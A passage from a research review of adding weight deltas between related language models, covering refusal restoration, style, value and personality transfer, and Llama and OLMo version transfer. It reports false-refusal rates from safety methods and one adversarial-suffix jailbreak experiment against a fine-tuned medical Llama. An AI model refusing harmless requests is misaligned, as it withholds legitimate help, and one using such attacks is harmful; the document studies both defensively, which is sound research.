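*Soteria* (2025), which uses RESTA as a baseline, reports large reductions in unsafe content in languages with a lot of training text, a moderate amount and little. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) strengthens refusals by finding a direction in a model's activations and writing it into the weights. Directions found with English prompts increased refusals in Arabic, and vice versa, though the size of the effect varied between models. However, *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) says researchers have made little effort to combine multilingual safety with cross-lingual transfer.

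### False refusals

A model can also become safer by refusing too much. RESTA's task tests would not reveal this, because they are all multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and math problems. A medical model could keep its score on all of them and still refuse to answer a patient who asks about a normal dose.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, measured false refusals directly. Their method, SPECTRA, moves a single direction from parent to descendant instead of a full weight delta. They average the parent's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones and subtract the second average from the first, which gives a refusal direction *r*. They then edit some of the descendant's weight matrices so that an output *h* becomes

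*h* + *β* × *r*, with *β* = *α* × *r*ᵀ*Πh*.

Here *α* sets the strength, and *Π* keeps only the part of *h* that lies along the directions most active on harmful prompts. The push towards refusal should therefore be large for a harmful request and almost zero for a harmless one.

The tests covered five published descendants of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. False refusals were measured on 1,000 harmless instructions. SafeMERGE, in the last column, is a rival method that restores safety by merging selected layers.

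| Descendant | Unsafe replies in its own field: before | After SPECTRA | Change in false refusals, SPECTRA | Change in false refusals, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points | +14.4 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 | +19.1 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.0% | +0.1 | +13.7 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 | +11.2 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 | +16.4 |

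The improvement in the Llama 2 finance model was two prompts out of 142. Scores on medical knowledge did not change, and those on law and finance moved by a few points in either direction. The largest loss was in the Gemma finance model, which fell from 91% to 86% on a general reading test. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength for each model and ran the rival methods themselves, so the comparison probably favours SPECTRA. Still, an increase of 11 to 19 points from a merging method is a good reason to run the same test on RESTA.

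A side experiment bears on why a parent's refusals can be restored at all. An automated attack that appends an optimised string to each request succeeded 31% of the time against the medical Llama model. Writing the parent's refusal direction into the model cut this to 4%, while writing in the model's own direction cut it only to 25%. The medical model could evidently still use the parent's direction. Its own refusal signal had weakened by about a quarter, and changes in earlier layers caused nearly all of that loss.

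### Alignment vectors and how expertly a model answers

In *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) made deltas that change how a model answers questions. They collected about 38,000 medical, financial and legal questions and had Claude 3 Sonnet write three answers to each: an expert one, a generic one, and one that declines to advise. They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic answers to declining. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gave a delta for each field, which they call an alignment vector.

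The evaluation recorded which of the three answers had the highest probability under the model. With the medical vector at a coefficient of 0.5, this was the expert answer on 95% of medical questions, while at −1.2 it was the answer that declined on 84%. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 labelled answers that the model had written itself.

According to the paper's abstract, the vectors transfer across fine-tuning stages of the same model. The evidence comes from one descendant, the same Mistral model after preference training on a safety dataset. As the coefficient of the medical vector went from −1 to 1, the share of questions on which the expert answer won rose by 81 points, while the model's preference for safe answers varied by only 11 points. The medical vector clearly works in this descendant, but this is an easy case because both changes came from preference training on one parent.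 The paper doesn't report whether the descendant lost any medical knowledge or general ability.

The vectors also affected fields other than the ones they were named for. Scaled by 0.5, the medical vector raised the share of expert answers from 81% to 100% in finance and from 78% to 100% in law. Scaled by −1.2, it made declining the most probable answer to about three quarters of the questions in both fields. It seems to control how readily the model gives detailed advice in general. This made it hard to control behaviour in the three fields separately. When Shahriar and colleagues combined the vectors to get a model that declines in medicine and finance but gives expert answers in law, it showed the intended behaviour on 46% of medical, 42% of financial and 78% of legal questions. A model trained for that combination reached at least 98% in each field.

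They also made a safety vector for Mistral. Adding it at full strength raised the preference for safe answers from 53% to 93%, but subtracting it gave inconsistent results and never made the model fully unsafe. RESTA depends on subtracting a delta and does so successfully, perhaps because its delta came from training on harmful answers. So we can't assume that subtracting a high-extraversion delta makes a model introverted. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by training high and low versions of every trait.

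### Style Arithmetic and what it means by transferability

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, also trained both ends of each scale, and then took the difference between them. For politeness, they had GPT-4o-mini write a polite and a rude answer to each of 7,000 instructions and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each set. The style vector is

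*T*(rude) − *T*(polite).

This equals the rude delta minus the polite delta, so anything both copies learned cancels out, as it does in comparisons of high-trait and low-trait models.

They added the vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had made from the same base model with much more elaborate training, including reinforcement learning. To measure how much of a style survived, they took the rate at which it changes with the coefficient in the Instruct model and divided it by the rate in the models they had trained. This ratio equals the retained range if the effect is linear.

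| Style | Measured by | Ratio on chat prompts | Ratio on mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| Difficult vocabulary | Syllables per word | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Complex sentences | Distance between grammatically linked words | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Rudeness | Classifier | 0.69 | not tested |
| Negative sentiment | Classifier | 0.35 | not tested |

Wang and colleagues count both columns as transfer, but the target model is the same in both and only the prompts differ, as in their test on Chinese prompts. These results show that a style learned from English conversation also appears in mathematics answers, and that a vector trained on English answers can make Chinese answers several hundred tokens longer with almost no loss of quality. They don't show that the vector would work in a model adapted to Chinese. Wang and colleagues also had no Chinese classifiers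 for sentiment and politeness, the two styles closest to values, so they didn't score those styles in Chinese. The programming test probably did use a different target model, a copy of Qwen2.5-3B that they had trained on a coding dataset. The vectors changed the length, vocabulary and sentence structure of its answers, and the code still ran in roughly 94% or more of them. Their experiments with Llama models tested only control of the trained models.

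Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratios to the Instruct model starting nearer the middle of a style, which leaves it less room to move than their trained models, which start at one extreme. They add that a style takes different forms in different tasks, since a longer mathematics answer needs more steps and a longer chat answer needs more examples. Alibaba's later training may also make the model harder to shift toward some styles. Negative sentiment, which chat training tends to discourage, has the lowest ratio on chat prompts, but rudeness does fairly well, so the evidence for this is weak.

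The loss of ability was modest, with accuracy on school mathematics staying between roughly 76% and 86% across all the coefficients tested. Rudeness did more damage to quality, even before any transfer. An automatic judge scored the rude source model 0.73 for quality and the polite one 0.95. The rude answers were also more negative. Going from polite to rude shifted the sentiment score about half as far as going from positive to negative, so a rudeness vector is partly a negativity vector.

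### From safety to named human values

Refusal, expertise and politeness are values only in a loose sense. Psychologists more often use the word for broad goals that people rank differently. Shalom Schwartz's list, which is commonly used, has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. No published experiment appears to have trained a delta on one of these ten values and added it to a descendant. The evidence on "value" deltas is mostly about harmlessness and helpfulness.

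*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) fine-tunes models on 594 descriptions of how a person might hold one of Schwartz's values, then tests them on new survey questions and on behaviour outside surveys. Subtracting the original weights from such a model would give a value delta, so the missing experiment, adding a value delta to a fine-tuned model, should take little extra work.

*RobotValues* (2026) reports transfer between tests, not between models. It trains Qwen3-VL-2B to choose a household robot's action according to whichever value the prompt names, and accuracy rises from 32% to 78%. On a separate test with Schwartz's values, the same model improves only from 48.0% to 53.5%. The model was trained to follow a value named in the prompt, which is different from acting on a particular value when the prompt names none.

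Like the safety deltas, a tradition delta would probably have at least some effect on a close descendant, since the arithmetic is the same whatever the delta contains. The style results suggest that the trait need not be one that chat training already rewards. Chat models are not trained to write tangled sentences, yet about half of that effect survived in Qwen's Instruct model.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. RESTA and SPECTRA restore something the parent had and its descendants had partly lost, and in the medical Llama model the parent's refusal direction still worked. Developers routinely train models to refuse, but they don't usually train them to respect tradition, so a tradition delta would have to introduce the value instead of repairing it. Benevolence is less clear because it overlaps with the helpfulness that chat training rewards. RESTA also needed only 100 examples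 because refusals are easy to train away, and there is no comparable shortcut for a value the parent never learned.

Values are also harder to measure than refusals. A judge can usually tell from one reply whether a model has refused, but not how much it values tradition. Chhabra and colleagues ran their general safety test with 100 prompts, while *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used about 31.8 million queries, or some 300,000 per model, to score 106 models on Schwartz's ten values. That study varied the context of each question, and comparing high and low versions of one model could take far fewer queries.

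A poor measure can also hide a real change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) shifted the activations of 14 models along a contrast between care and authority, two of the concerns that moral foundations theory treats as the basis of moral judgement. Answers to a question about political ideology changed as predicted in only four of the models. The paper attributes this partly to the noise in relying on a single question and partly to chat training that discourages models from stating a political position. The same two factors could explain why a value delta seemed to fail in a descendant.

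Values also differ from refusal because they can conflict with one another. Schwartz's theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Steering Geometry* (2026) finds the same arrangement in language models, where compatible values have similar directions and conflicting values have dissimilar or opposed ones. If weight deltas follow this pattern, adding one for tradition would also weaken self-direction and stimulation. A transfer test would then have to score all ten values, since a descendant could gain the intended value but end up with a different balance among the rest.

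## Deltas moved between successive versions of a model, 2025

So far, the model that supplied a delta and the model that received it have shared a parent checkpoint. Developers replace these checkpoints often, and a delta made for Llama 3.0 has a different starting point from one made for Llama 3.1. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the old delta still works on the new version in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. If it does, people who have fine-tuned a model for a task or a language don't have to repeat the training after every release.

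Successive versions of a model are usually less closely related than a model and its fine-tuned versions, because the new version is not trained from the old one. Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, is related to Llama 3.0 Instruct but not descended from it. Moving a delta between versions therefore tests whether it still works when the two models are less closely related.

### The hypothesis

Write *V*₁ and *V*₂ for two versions of a model before fine-tuning, and *V*₁′ and *V*₂′ for the same versions afterwards. Lin and colleagues hypothesise that if the training data and procedure are the same or similar, both versions move by nearly the same amount:

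*V*₁′ − *V*₁ ≈ *V*₂′ − *V*₂.

We could then approximate the fine-tuned second version without training it:

*V*₂′ ≈ *V*₂ + (*V*₁′ − *V*₁).

Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.60 in the first version and from 0.70 to 0.82 in the second. Adding the first version's change to the second version's starting weight gives 0.80, which is 0.02 short of the fine-tuned value. This error is the difference between the two changes, 0.12 − 0.10. The gap of 0.20 between the starting weights affects the error only indirectly, because models that start further apart are more likely to change in different ways.

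In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared such changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two deltas point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The instruction deltas of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were notably similar, which the team attributes to shared training data. The deltas of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model were almost perpendicular, even though both models started from Llama-3.1-8B. Similar training may therefore matter more than an identical starting point in making two deltas match. However, cosine similarity ignores the length of the deltas, so these results support only part of the hypothesis.

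### Instruction deltas between Llama 3.0 and 3.1

Lin and colleagues subtracted each 8-billion-parameter base model from its Instruct version and added the difference to the other base model. The table gives accuracy in percent. MATH consists of competition math problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
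| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 delta | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 delta | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |

Adding the Llama 3.0 delta to the Llama 3.1 base raised its IFEval score from 36.4% to 83.3%, above that of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. On the other tests in the table, the newer base did not make up for what the older instruction training lacked, and the combined model scored much closer to Llama 3.0 Instruct than to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On MATH, for instance, it scored 29.9%, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct and 50.3% for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Adding the Llama 3.1 delta to the Llama 3.0 base gave it most of Llama 3.1 Instruct's mathematical ability.

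Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. With the Llama 3 delta added, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score. Its MATH score was 49.8%, close to Llama 3 Instruct's 50.0% and well below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 66.2%.

These cases are easy because the two 8B base models are so alike. Their scores in Lin and colleagues' tests differ by at most two points. Plain addition would fail between unrelated networks, so its success suggests that the two versions share much of their training history.

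Deltas from later stages of training also transferred. Tülu 3 is a chat model that other researchers built on the Llama 3.1 base, first with example answers, then with preference training, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Adding the delta from the first stage to Llama 3.0 raised its IFEval score from 34.5% to 69.1%. Adding the delta that also included preference training instead raised it to 82.9%. Preference training is a common way to shape a model's behavior, so this result bears more on value transfer than the mathematics scores do.

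### Language deltas and the Sinhala exception

Lin and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, using about 15,000 instructions for each language. They added each resulting delta to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the updated model on Global MMLU, which contains translated MMLU questions.

| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
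| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + delta | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Adding the deltas from fine-tuned Llama 3.0 models to Llama 3.1 raised its score from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but lowered it from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. Llama 3.1 already scored four points higher in Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, so it had apparently learned at least as much as the older model did from 14,500 Sinhala examples. In Turkish and Malagasy, the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 models still scored higher than Llama 3.1, so their deltas could improve it. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reusing a language delta only while the older fine-tuned model still outperforms the new general one.

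Part of the Turkish gain may come from the delta teaching Llama 3.1 Instruct to handle the question format, rather than from better Turkish. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored barely above chance on the Turkish test, and below its predecessor, yet it answered about half of Valero and colleagues' Basque questions correctly. The tests are different, but a model that can answer that many questions in Basque should do better than near chance in Turkish.

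Cao and colleagues also moved a specialised delta from a medical model built on Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 base. The resulting model performed about as well on medical tests as the original medical model.

### Five checkpoints of OLMo 2

Llama 3.0 and 3.1 provide only one pair of versions, so Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B to vary the relationship between source and target. Its developers also released checkpoints saved during pretraining. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps of general pretraining on web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used better web text and specialised material to strengthen science and mathematics.

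The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, computed the five deltas and added each one to the other four checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + delta from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
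| + delta from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + delta from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + delta from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + delta from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The delta from checkpoint 4 raised checkpoint 5's score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly more than direct fine-tuning did (75.5%). The delta from checkpoint 1 cut the same model's score to 19.6%. The two late deltas lowered the scores of the three early checkpoints by between 0.4 and 3.4 points.

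Lin and colleagues see two groups of checkpoints, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. Moving a delta within a group raises the score, while moving one between groups usually lowers it. The exception is the delta from checkpoint 3, which added four or five points to both checkpoints 4 and 5.

The groups divide between checkpoints 3 and 4, which are only 6,000 training steps apart. The training text changed between them, and GSM8K accuracy rose by 40 points. Deltas transfer with some success between checkpoints 2 and 3, which are 329,000 steps apart, so the number of steps does not explain the division.

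Even a harmful delta can be a good starting point for more training. When Lin and colleagues added the delta from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 5, the resulting model scored 19.6%. Fine-tuning it raised the score to 78.6%, three points above fine-tuning checkpoint 5 directly. The comparison favours transfer somewhat, because the delta already included a round of training on the same examples. Still, someone who can train the target model needn't worry much about choosing the best delta.

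### How researchers measure linear connectivity

Lin and colleagues explain the groups by linear connectivity. To test whether models *A* and *B* are linearly connected, researchers build a series of models on the straight line between them,

(1 − *μ*) × *A* + *μ* × *B*,

with *μ* running from 0 to 1, and test each one. *A* and *B* count as connected if, in the wording of *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), there is no "significant loss barrier or performance drop" along the way. This leaves some room for judgement about what is significant.

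Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, ran this test on versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, then on Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, and saved a version after each. They fine-tuned the original and the later versions to classify biomedical sentences, then tested 25 evenly spaced models between the fine-tuned original and each fine-tuned later version. Accuracy dipped only slightly near the midpoint. When they replaced the later version with a RoBERTa they had pretrained from scratch, accuracy fell sharply in the middle.

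Qin and colleagues also applied the weight changes from fine-tuning the original RoBERTa to the later versions. The benefit shrank quickly during the first steps of continued pretraining and then levelled off, but the later versions still scored well above what they scored without the changes. The changes worked best on the version that had just trained on news, although it had trained the longest. That version was also better connected to the original than the one that had just trained on reviews. Qin and colleagues suggest that news most resembles RoBERTa's original training text. As with OLMo 2, the kind of text mattered more than the amount of training.

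One plausible reason connectivity should predict transfer is that two fine-tuned versions in the same low-loss region, with no ridge between them, probably got there through similar weight changes. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) offers another reason, based on how models solve tasks. Its experiments added a cue to the training data that could reveal the right answer. Fine-tuned models that were no longer linearly connected to the pretrained one also reacted differently when the cue changed, which suggests that they had come to rely on different features of the input. A delta adjusts the mechanism its source model uses, so it should help little in a target that solves the task another way. On this account, the second stage of OLMo 2's training changed how the model does arithmetic, and the early deltas disrupted the new method.

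The link between connectivity and transfer is still indirect, since transfer normally produces a model that isn't on the line being tested. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) also warns that a shared training history does not guarantee that fine-tuned checkpoints can be merged safely. Lin and colleagues report no interpolation test for OLMo 2 and infer connectivity from the transfer scores, so those scores cannot also be evidence that connectivity predicts transfer. Qin and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured both, though only in a small model and on classification tasks.

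### Nearness and a capable target

Lin and colleagues concluded from the OLMo 2 scores that the target must also be capable enough to use the delta. The distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, so nearness cannot explain why the delta from checkpoint 3 helps checkpoint 4 but the delta from checkpoint 4 does not help checkpoint 3. In six of the ten pairs, adding one checkpoint's delta to the other raised the score in at least one direction, and in all six the later checkpoint gained more. For example, checkpoint 3 gained 15.4 points from the delta of checkpoint 2, while checkpoint 2 gained only 5.6 from the delta of checkpoint 3.

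Results on MATH500, a subset of MATH, also fit this condition. Within the early group, only checkpoint 3 gained from the others' deltas. Checkpoints 1 and 2 lost between two and seven points, and for checkpoint 1 even direct fine-tuning lowered the score. The clearest case is an even earlier checkpoint that scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Deltas from the finished OLMo 2 chat models left it unable to solve math problems or follow instructions.

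Lin and colleagues do not rule out another possible cause of the asymmetry. Fine-tuning raised checkpoint 3 by 36 points and checkpoint 4 by only 11, because checkpoint 4 had already learned much of the mathematics in pretraining. Checkpoint 4's delta may therefore leave out what checkpoint 3 still needed to learn. That would explain why checkpoint 3 gained nothing from it, even though checkpoint 3 could use the delta from checkpoint 2.

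The content of the delta matters. The mathematics delta from checkpoint 5 left checkpoint 3's GSM8K score unchanged at 24.0%. The delta from the finished OLMo 2 Instruct, which comes from much broader training and from about as far away, raised that score to 40.2%. It also raised IFEval from 15.7% to 68.3%, the same 52.6-point gain that instruction training had given OLMo 2 itself (from 23.0% to 75.6%). Instruction following therefore transferred across a distance at which the narrower mathematics delta had failed.

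*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, by Gu, Fu and colleagues, reports that small add-on modules trained on one version of a model often perform substantially worse on the next. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached LoRA add-ons made for Llama 3.1 8B to several updated versions of it and found that the outcome depended on how the base model had changed. *Heirloom* (2026) covers a case in which the old delta cannot be added at all. A phone adapts a model to its owner's preferences, then receives a new base model with fewer layers, most of them of a different type, and a larger vocabulary with different token numbers. The new model has no weights that match the old personal delta. Methods that realign a delta before adding it try to overcome such differences between versions.

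### From skills to traits

Lin and colleagues tested mathematics, knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following, but no personality traits or values. Their results therefore don't show how much of a delta's effect on extraversion would survive a move from Llama 3.0 to 3.1. The closest evidence on personality comes from persona directions taken from OLMo 3 checkpoints, but these are directions in activations, not weight deltas.

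The hypothesis does not depend on what the training teaches. If someone trained both Llama versions on the same extraverted dialogues, we should expect two similar deltas, and comparing them would be an easy first test. The IFEval results are encouraging. Writing in all capitals when asked is closer to a manner of speaking than solving an equation is, and it transferred almost intact from the finished OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3. A target model probably needs less ability to sound talkative than to do algebra, but it still has to write fluently, which could be a problem in a language it handles poorly.

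The Sinhala case suggests that a new version may already differ from the old one in the trait that the delta was meant to change. If Llama 3.1 is already more agreeable than Llama 3.0, a high-agreeableness delta could reach the top of the scale and appear to fail. A separate test with the low-agreeableness delta would help show whether this had happened. A mismatched delta also cut checkpoint 5's mathematics score by 46 points, and a personality interview might not reveal such a loss, so anyone moving a trait between versions should test skills as well as personality.

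## Personality deltas in role-playing and vision models, September 2025

In September 2025, Sun and colleagues published *Personality Vector*, which appears to be the first direct test of adding a personality delta to other models derived from the same base model. They presented it that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. They tested role-playing models, a vision model, and Korean and Chinese models. For a role-playing model, the delta has to change the personality without losing the character, so a model playing Beethoven should become more extraverted but still be recognizable as Beethoven.

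### Ten trait-trained models

Sun and colleagues trained ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on *BIG5-CHAT*, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five dimension. Each copy trained on 10,000 dialogues three times, which took about 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors. They used ordinary training on example replies because Li and colleagues had found that it conveyed personality better than preference training. They then subtracted the parent's weights from each copy's weights to get ten trait deltas.

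The interviewer's instructions asked every model to imagine being a real person instead of a language model. The table gives the resulting BFI scores.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-trait model | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Parent | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low-trait model | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
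| Gap between high and low | 2.94 | 2.87 | 2.53 | 3.36 | 2.18 |

The parent model is already agreeable and fairly calm, so training had little room to raise agreeableness or lower neuroticism. High-agreeableness training raised the agreeableness score by only 0.45, while low-agreeableness training lowered it by 2.91. Neuroticism rose by 1.81 when trained up and fell by only 0.37 when trained down.

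Adding a delta back to the parent with coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 changed the trait steadily. The correlation between the coefficient and the BFI score was above 0.9, and the effect kept growing past 1.0. The team also prompted each model for a 300-word self-introduction. At 2.0, the low-agreeableness model's introduction included the line "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game." Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, stayed about the same across this range of coefficients.

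Subtraction worked less well. Subtracting the high-extraversion delta lowered extraversion from 2.80 to 1.35, as intended. Subtracting a low-trait delta should have raised the score, but Sun and colleagues' table shows a fall on all five dimensions, although they write that the scores rose. Agreeableness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 3.60.

This is probably because the ten deltas have much in common. Any two have a cosine similarity above 0.3, even when they come from opposite ends of a dimension. All ten training runs taught the model to chat like a person, and subtracting any delta removes some of that. After a subtraction, the models began to answer that, as an AI, they had no feelings, and a judge tends to score such answers low on any trait.

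### The transfer recipe

Sun and colleagues made role-playing models by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Character-LLM, a dataset that teaches a model to speak as a particular person, such as Beethoven or Hermione Granger. They then thinned the character delta, *d*, and the trait delta, *t*, with DaRE and added both to the parent model, *P*, as *P* + 0.6 × *d* + 1.4 × *t*.

The team followed the same steps for the Korean model and used TIES instead of DaRE for the vision model. They give no reason for choosing 0.6 and 1.4. It may not be a coincidence that the two numbers add up to 2.0, because when the team combined five trait deltas in the parent, AlpacaEval scores declined once the coefficients summed to more than 2.0.

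Both scaling factors strengthen the trait relative to the character. Multiplying the trait delta by 1.4 makes it stronger than in the model that supplied it, and multiplying the character delta by 0.6 removes 40% of the change that turned the parent into Beethoven. Weakening the character also brings the model closer to the parent, which by itself could make an introvert like Beethoven more extraverted. Sun and colleagues don't report scores for *P* + 0.6 × *d*, which would show that effect, or a test of adding the trait delta directly to the finished character.

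### Beethoven, Hermione, Voldemort and Newton

The Beethoven model scored 2.4 for extraversion. Rebuilt with the high-extraversion delta, it scored 3.9.

A rough calculation suggests that the weakened character explains little of this rise. The parent scores 2.80 and the full Beethoven 2.4, so if the score changes in proportion to the character delta, a 60% Beethoven would score 2.80 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 2.56. That accounts for 0.16 of the 1.5 points and leaves 1.34 for the trait delta. In the parent, the same delta added 1.68 points with a smaller coefficient, 1.0. The delta therefore had a little under 60% of its original effect per unit of coefficient. This is one trait in one character, and the proportionality is an assumption. The top of the scale is unlikely to explain the weaker effect, because 3.9 is well below 5.

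Sun and colleagues report similar results for other characters and print one pair of answers for each of four. The table summarises them.

| Character | Delta added | Question | Original answer | Answer with the delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | High extraversion | Outgoing? | A loner who would rather compose than go to social gatherings | A "social butterfly" who loves to meet new people |
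| Hermione | Low neuroticism | Worries a lot? | Worries about Ron, Harry and their mission to defeat Voldemort | Likes to be prepared and doesn't get overly anxious |
| Voldemort | Low conscientiousness | Makes plans and follows through? | A master of strategy who does not tolerate failure | Plans are for the weak, and he simply acts |
| Newton | Low openness | Active imagination? | Yes, because it helps scientists find new ideas | No, because he relies on reason, observation and experiment |

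All four answers show the intended trait, but some stay closer to the original character than others. Newton still talks like a scientist. Voldemort keeps his contempt and his interest in power, but he makes no plans, so he is hard to recognise from the books. Hermione no longer mentions her friends or her mission, and her answer could come from any well-organised person. Beethoven no longer mentions music. Without the delta, he described an isolated childhood when asked whether he is ever shy. With the delta, he gives his name and calls himself a genius and a master of his craft, but says nothing about his life.

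Some change in the character is intended, since an outgoing Beethoven can't also be a loner, but extraversion gives him no reason to forget his profession or childhood. The loss could come from the missing 40% of the character training or from the trait delta, whose training dialogues are everyday small talk in which no speaker plays Beethoven. Asking *P* + 0.6 × *d* the same questions would help to separate these explanations. Four answers that the researchers selected can't show how often such losses occur.

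Sun and colleagues report no measure of how faithfully the rebuilt models play their characters. They could have given the rebuilt Beethoven the same request for a 300-word introduction and checked the response for biographical facts. They could also have used the interviews to measure the four personality dimensions that the delta was not supposed to change, to see whether making Beethoven more extraverted also made him much more agreeable.

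### A vision model with a personality

A vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers, a small projector module converts those numbers into input for the language model, and the language model writes the reply. A trait delta fits only the language model, so Sun and colleagues separated that part from Llama-3.1-8B-Vision, applied their recipe to it, and reattached the encoder and projector unchanged.

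This test is probably weak evidence of how well a delta survives further training. qresearch, which made the vision model in the experiment (*llama-3.1-8B-vision-378*), writes on the model's page that it trained the projector for Llama 3 and then applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It mentions no training of the language model itself. If the language model's weights are unchanged from the parent's, *d* is zero, and so is 0.6 × *d*. TIES then has no conflicts to resolve and only trims the trait delta. The result is the parent with a strong personality delta and the ability to process images. Sun and colleagues don't report the size of *d*, but anyone can check it by subtracting one published set of weights from the other.

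The projector had itself been transferred from one version of Llama to the next. In an early description, qresearch called the model a "slapped-together release" and said it would be a miracle if it worked.

The experiment does show whether a personality learned from written dialogue affects how a model responds to pictures. Sun and colleagues used PsychoFlickr, a collection of photographs that Flickr users had marked as favourites, together with the users' Big Five scores. They chose 200 photographs, 20 for the high end and 20 for the low end of each trait, from the favourites of people who were strongly at that end. They then gave the high-trait and low-trait models the same photograph and asked how the scene made them feel. Ten people judged which reply gave the more favourable impression of the scene, or called it a tie.

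According to Sun and colleagues, the models clearly preferred photographs that matched their personality. An extraverted model might sound enthusiastic about any photograph, so the most informative cases are those where introverts chose the photograph and the introverted model replied more warmly. The comparison also omits the vision model without a delta, so it can show that the two personalities differ but not which one moved away from the original. The team didn't give the vision models the BFI interview, so there is no retained range to calculate.

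On MMBench, a test of image understanding, the models with a delta scored slightly below the original. The drop was about the same across coefficients.

### One parent and no rival methods

Every transfer in the study starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues repeated the scaling and combination experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found similar patterns, but they didn't add its deltas to any of Qwen's descendants. Meta had instruction-tuned the Llama parent, so it could hold a conversation and describe itself before the trait training began. A parent that had only been pretrained would have to learn both conversation and personality, so its trait deltas would probably contain much more than the trait.

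The study also does not compare adding deltas with training the character model directly, so it does not show which method keeps more of the character. Training ten personalities for one character, at 40 minutes each, would take less than seven hours on two A100s. Adding deltas therefore saves little time for a single descendant, but it is worthwhile for many descendants or for adjusting a trait's strength without retraining. Direct training might give a stronger trait, but 10,000 dialogues of small talk could also erase more of the Beethoven character.

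Telling the model in its prompt to be outgoing takes even less work. In the parent model, such prompts controlled five traits at once better than added deltas did, with an average correlation between intended and measured BFI scores of 0.83, against 0.65 for the best way of combining deltas. In the self-introductions, where the team counted words associated with each trait, the two methods were about equal (0.29 and 0.30). A role-playing model's prompt usually describes its character already, so prompting was an obvious comparison to make with Beethoven.

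### Big Five adapters in 2026

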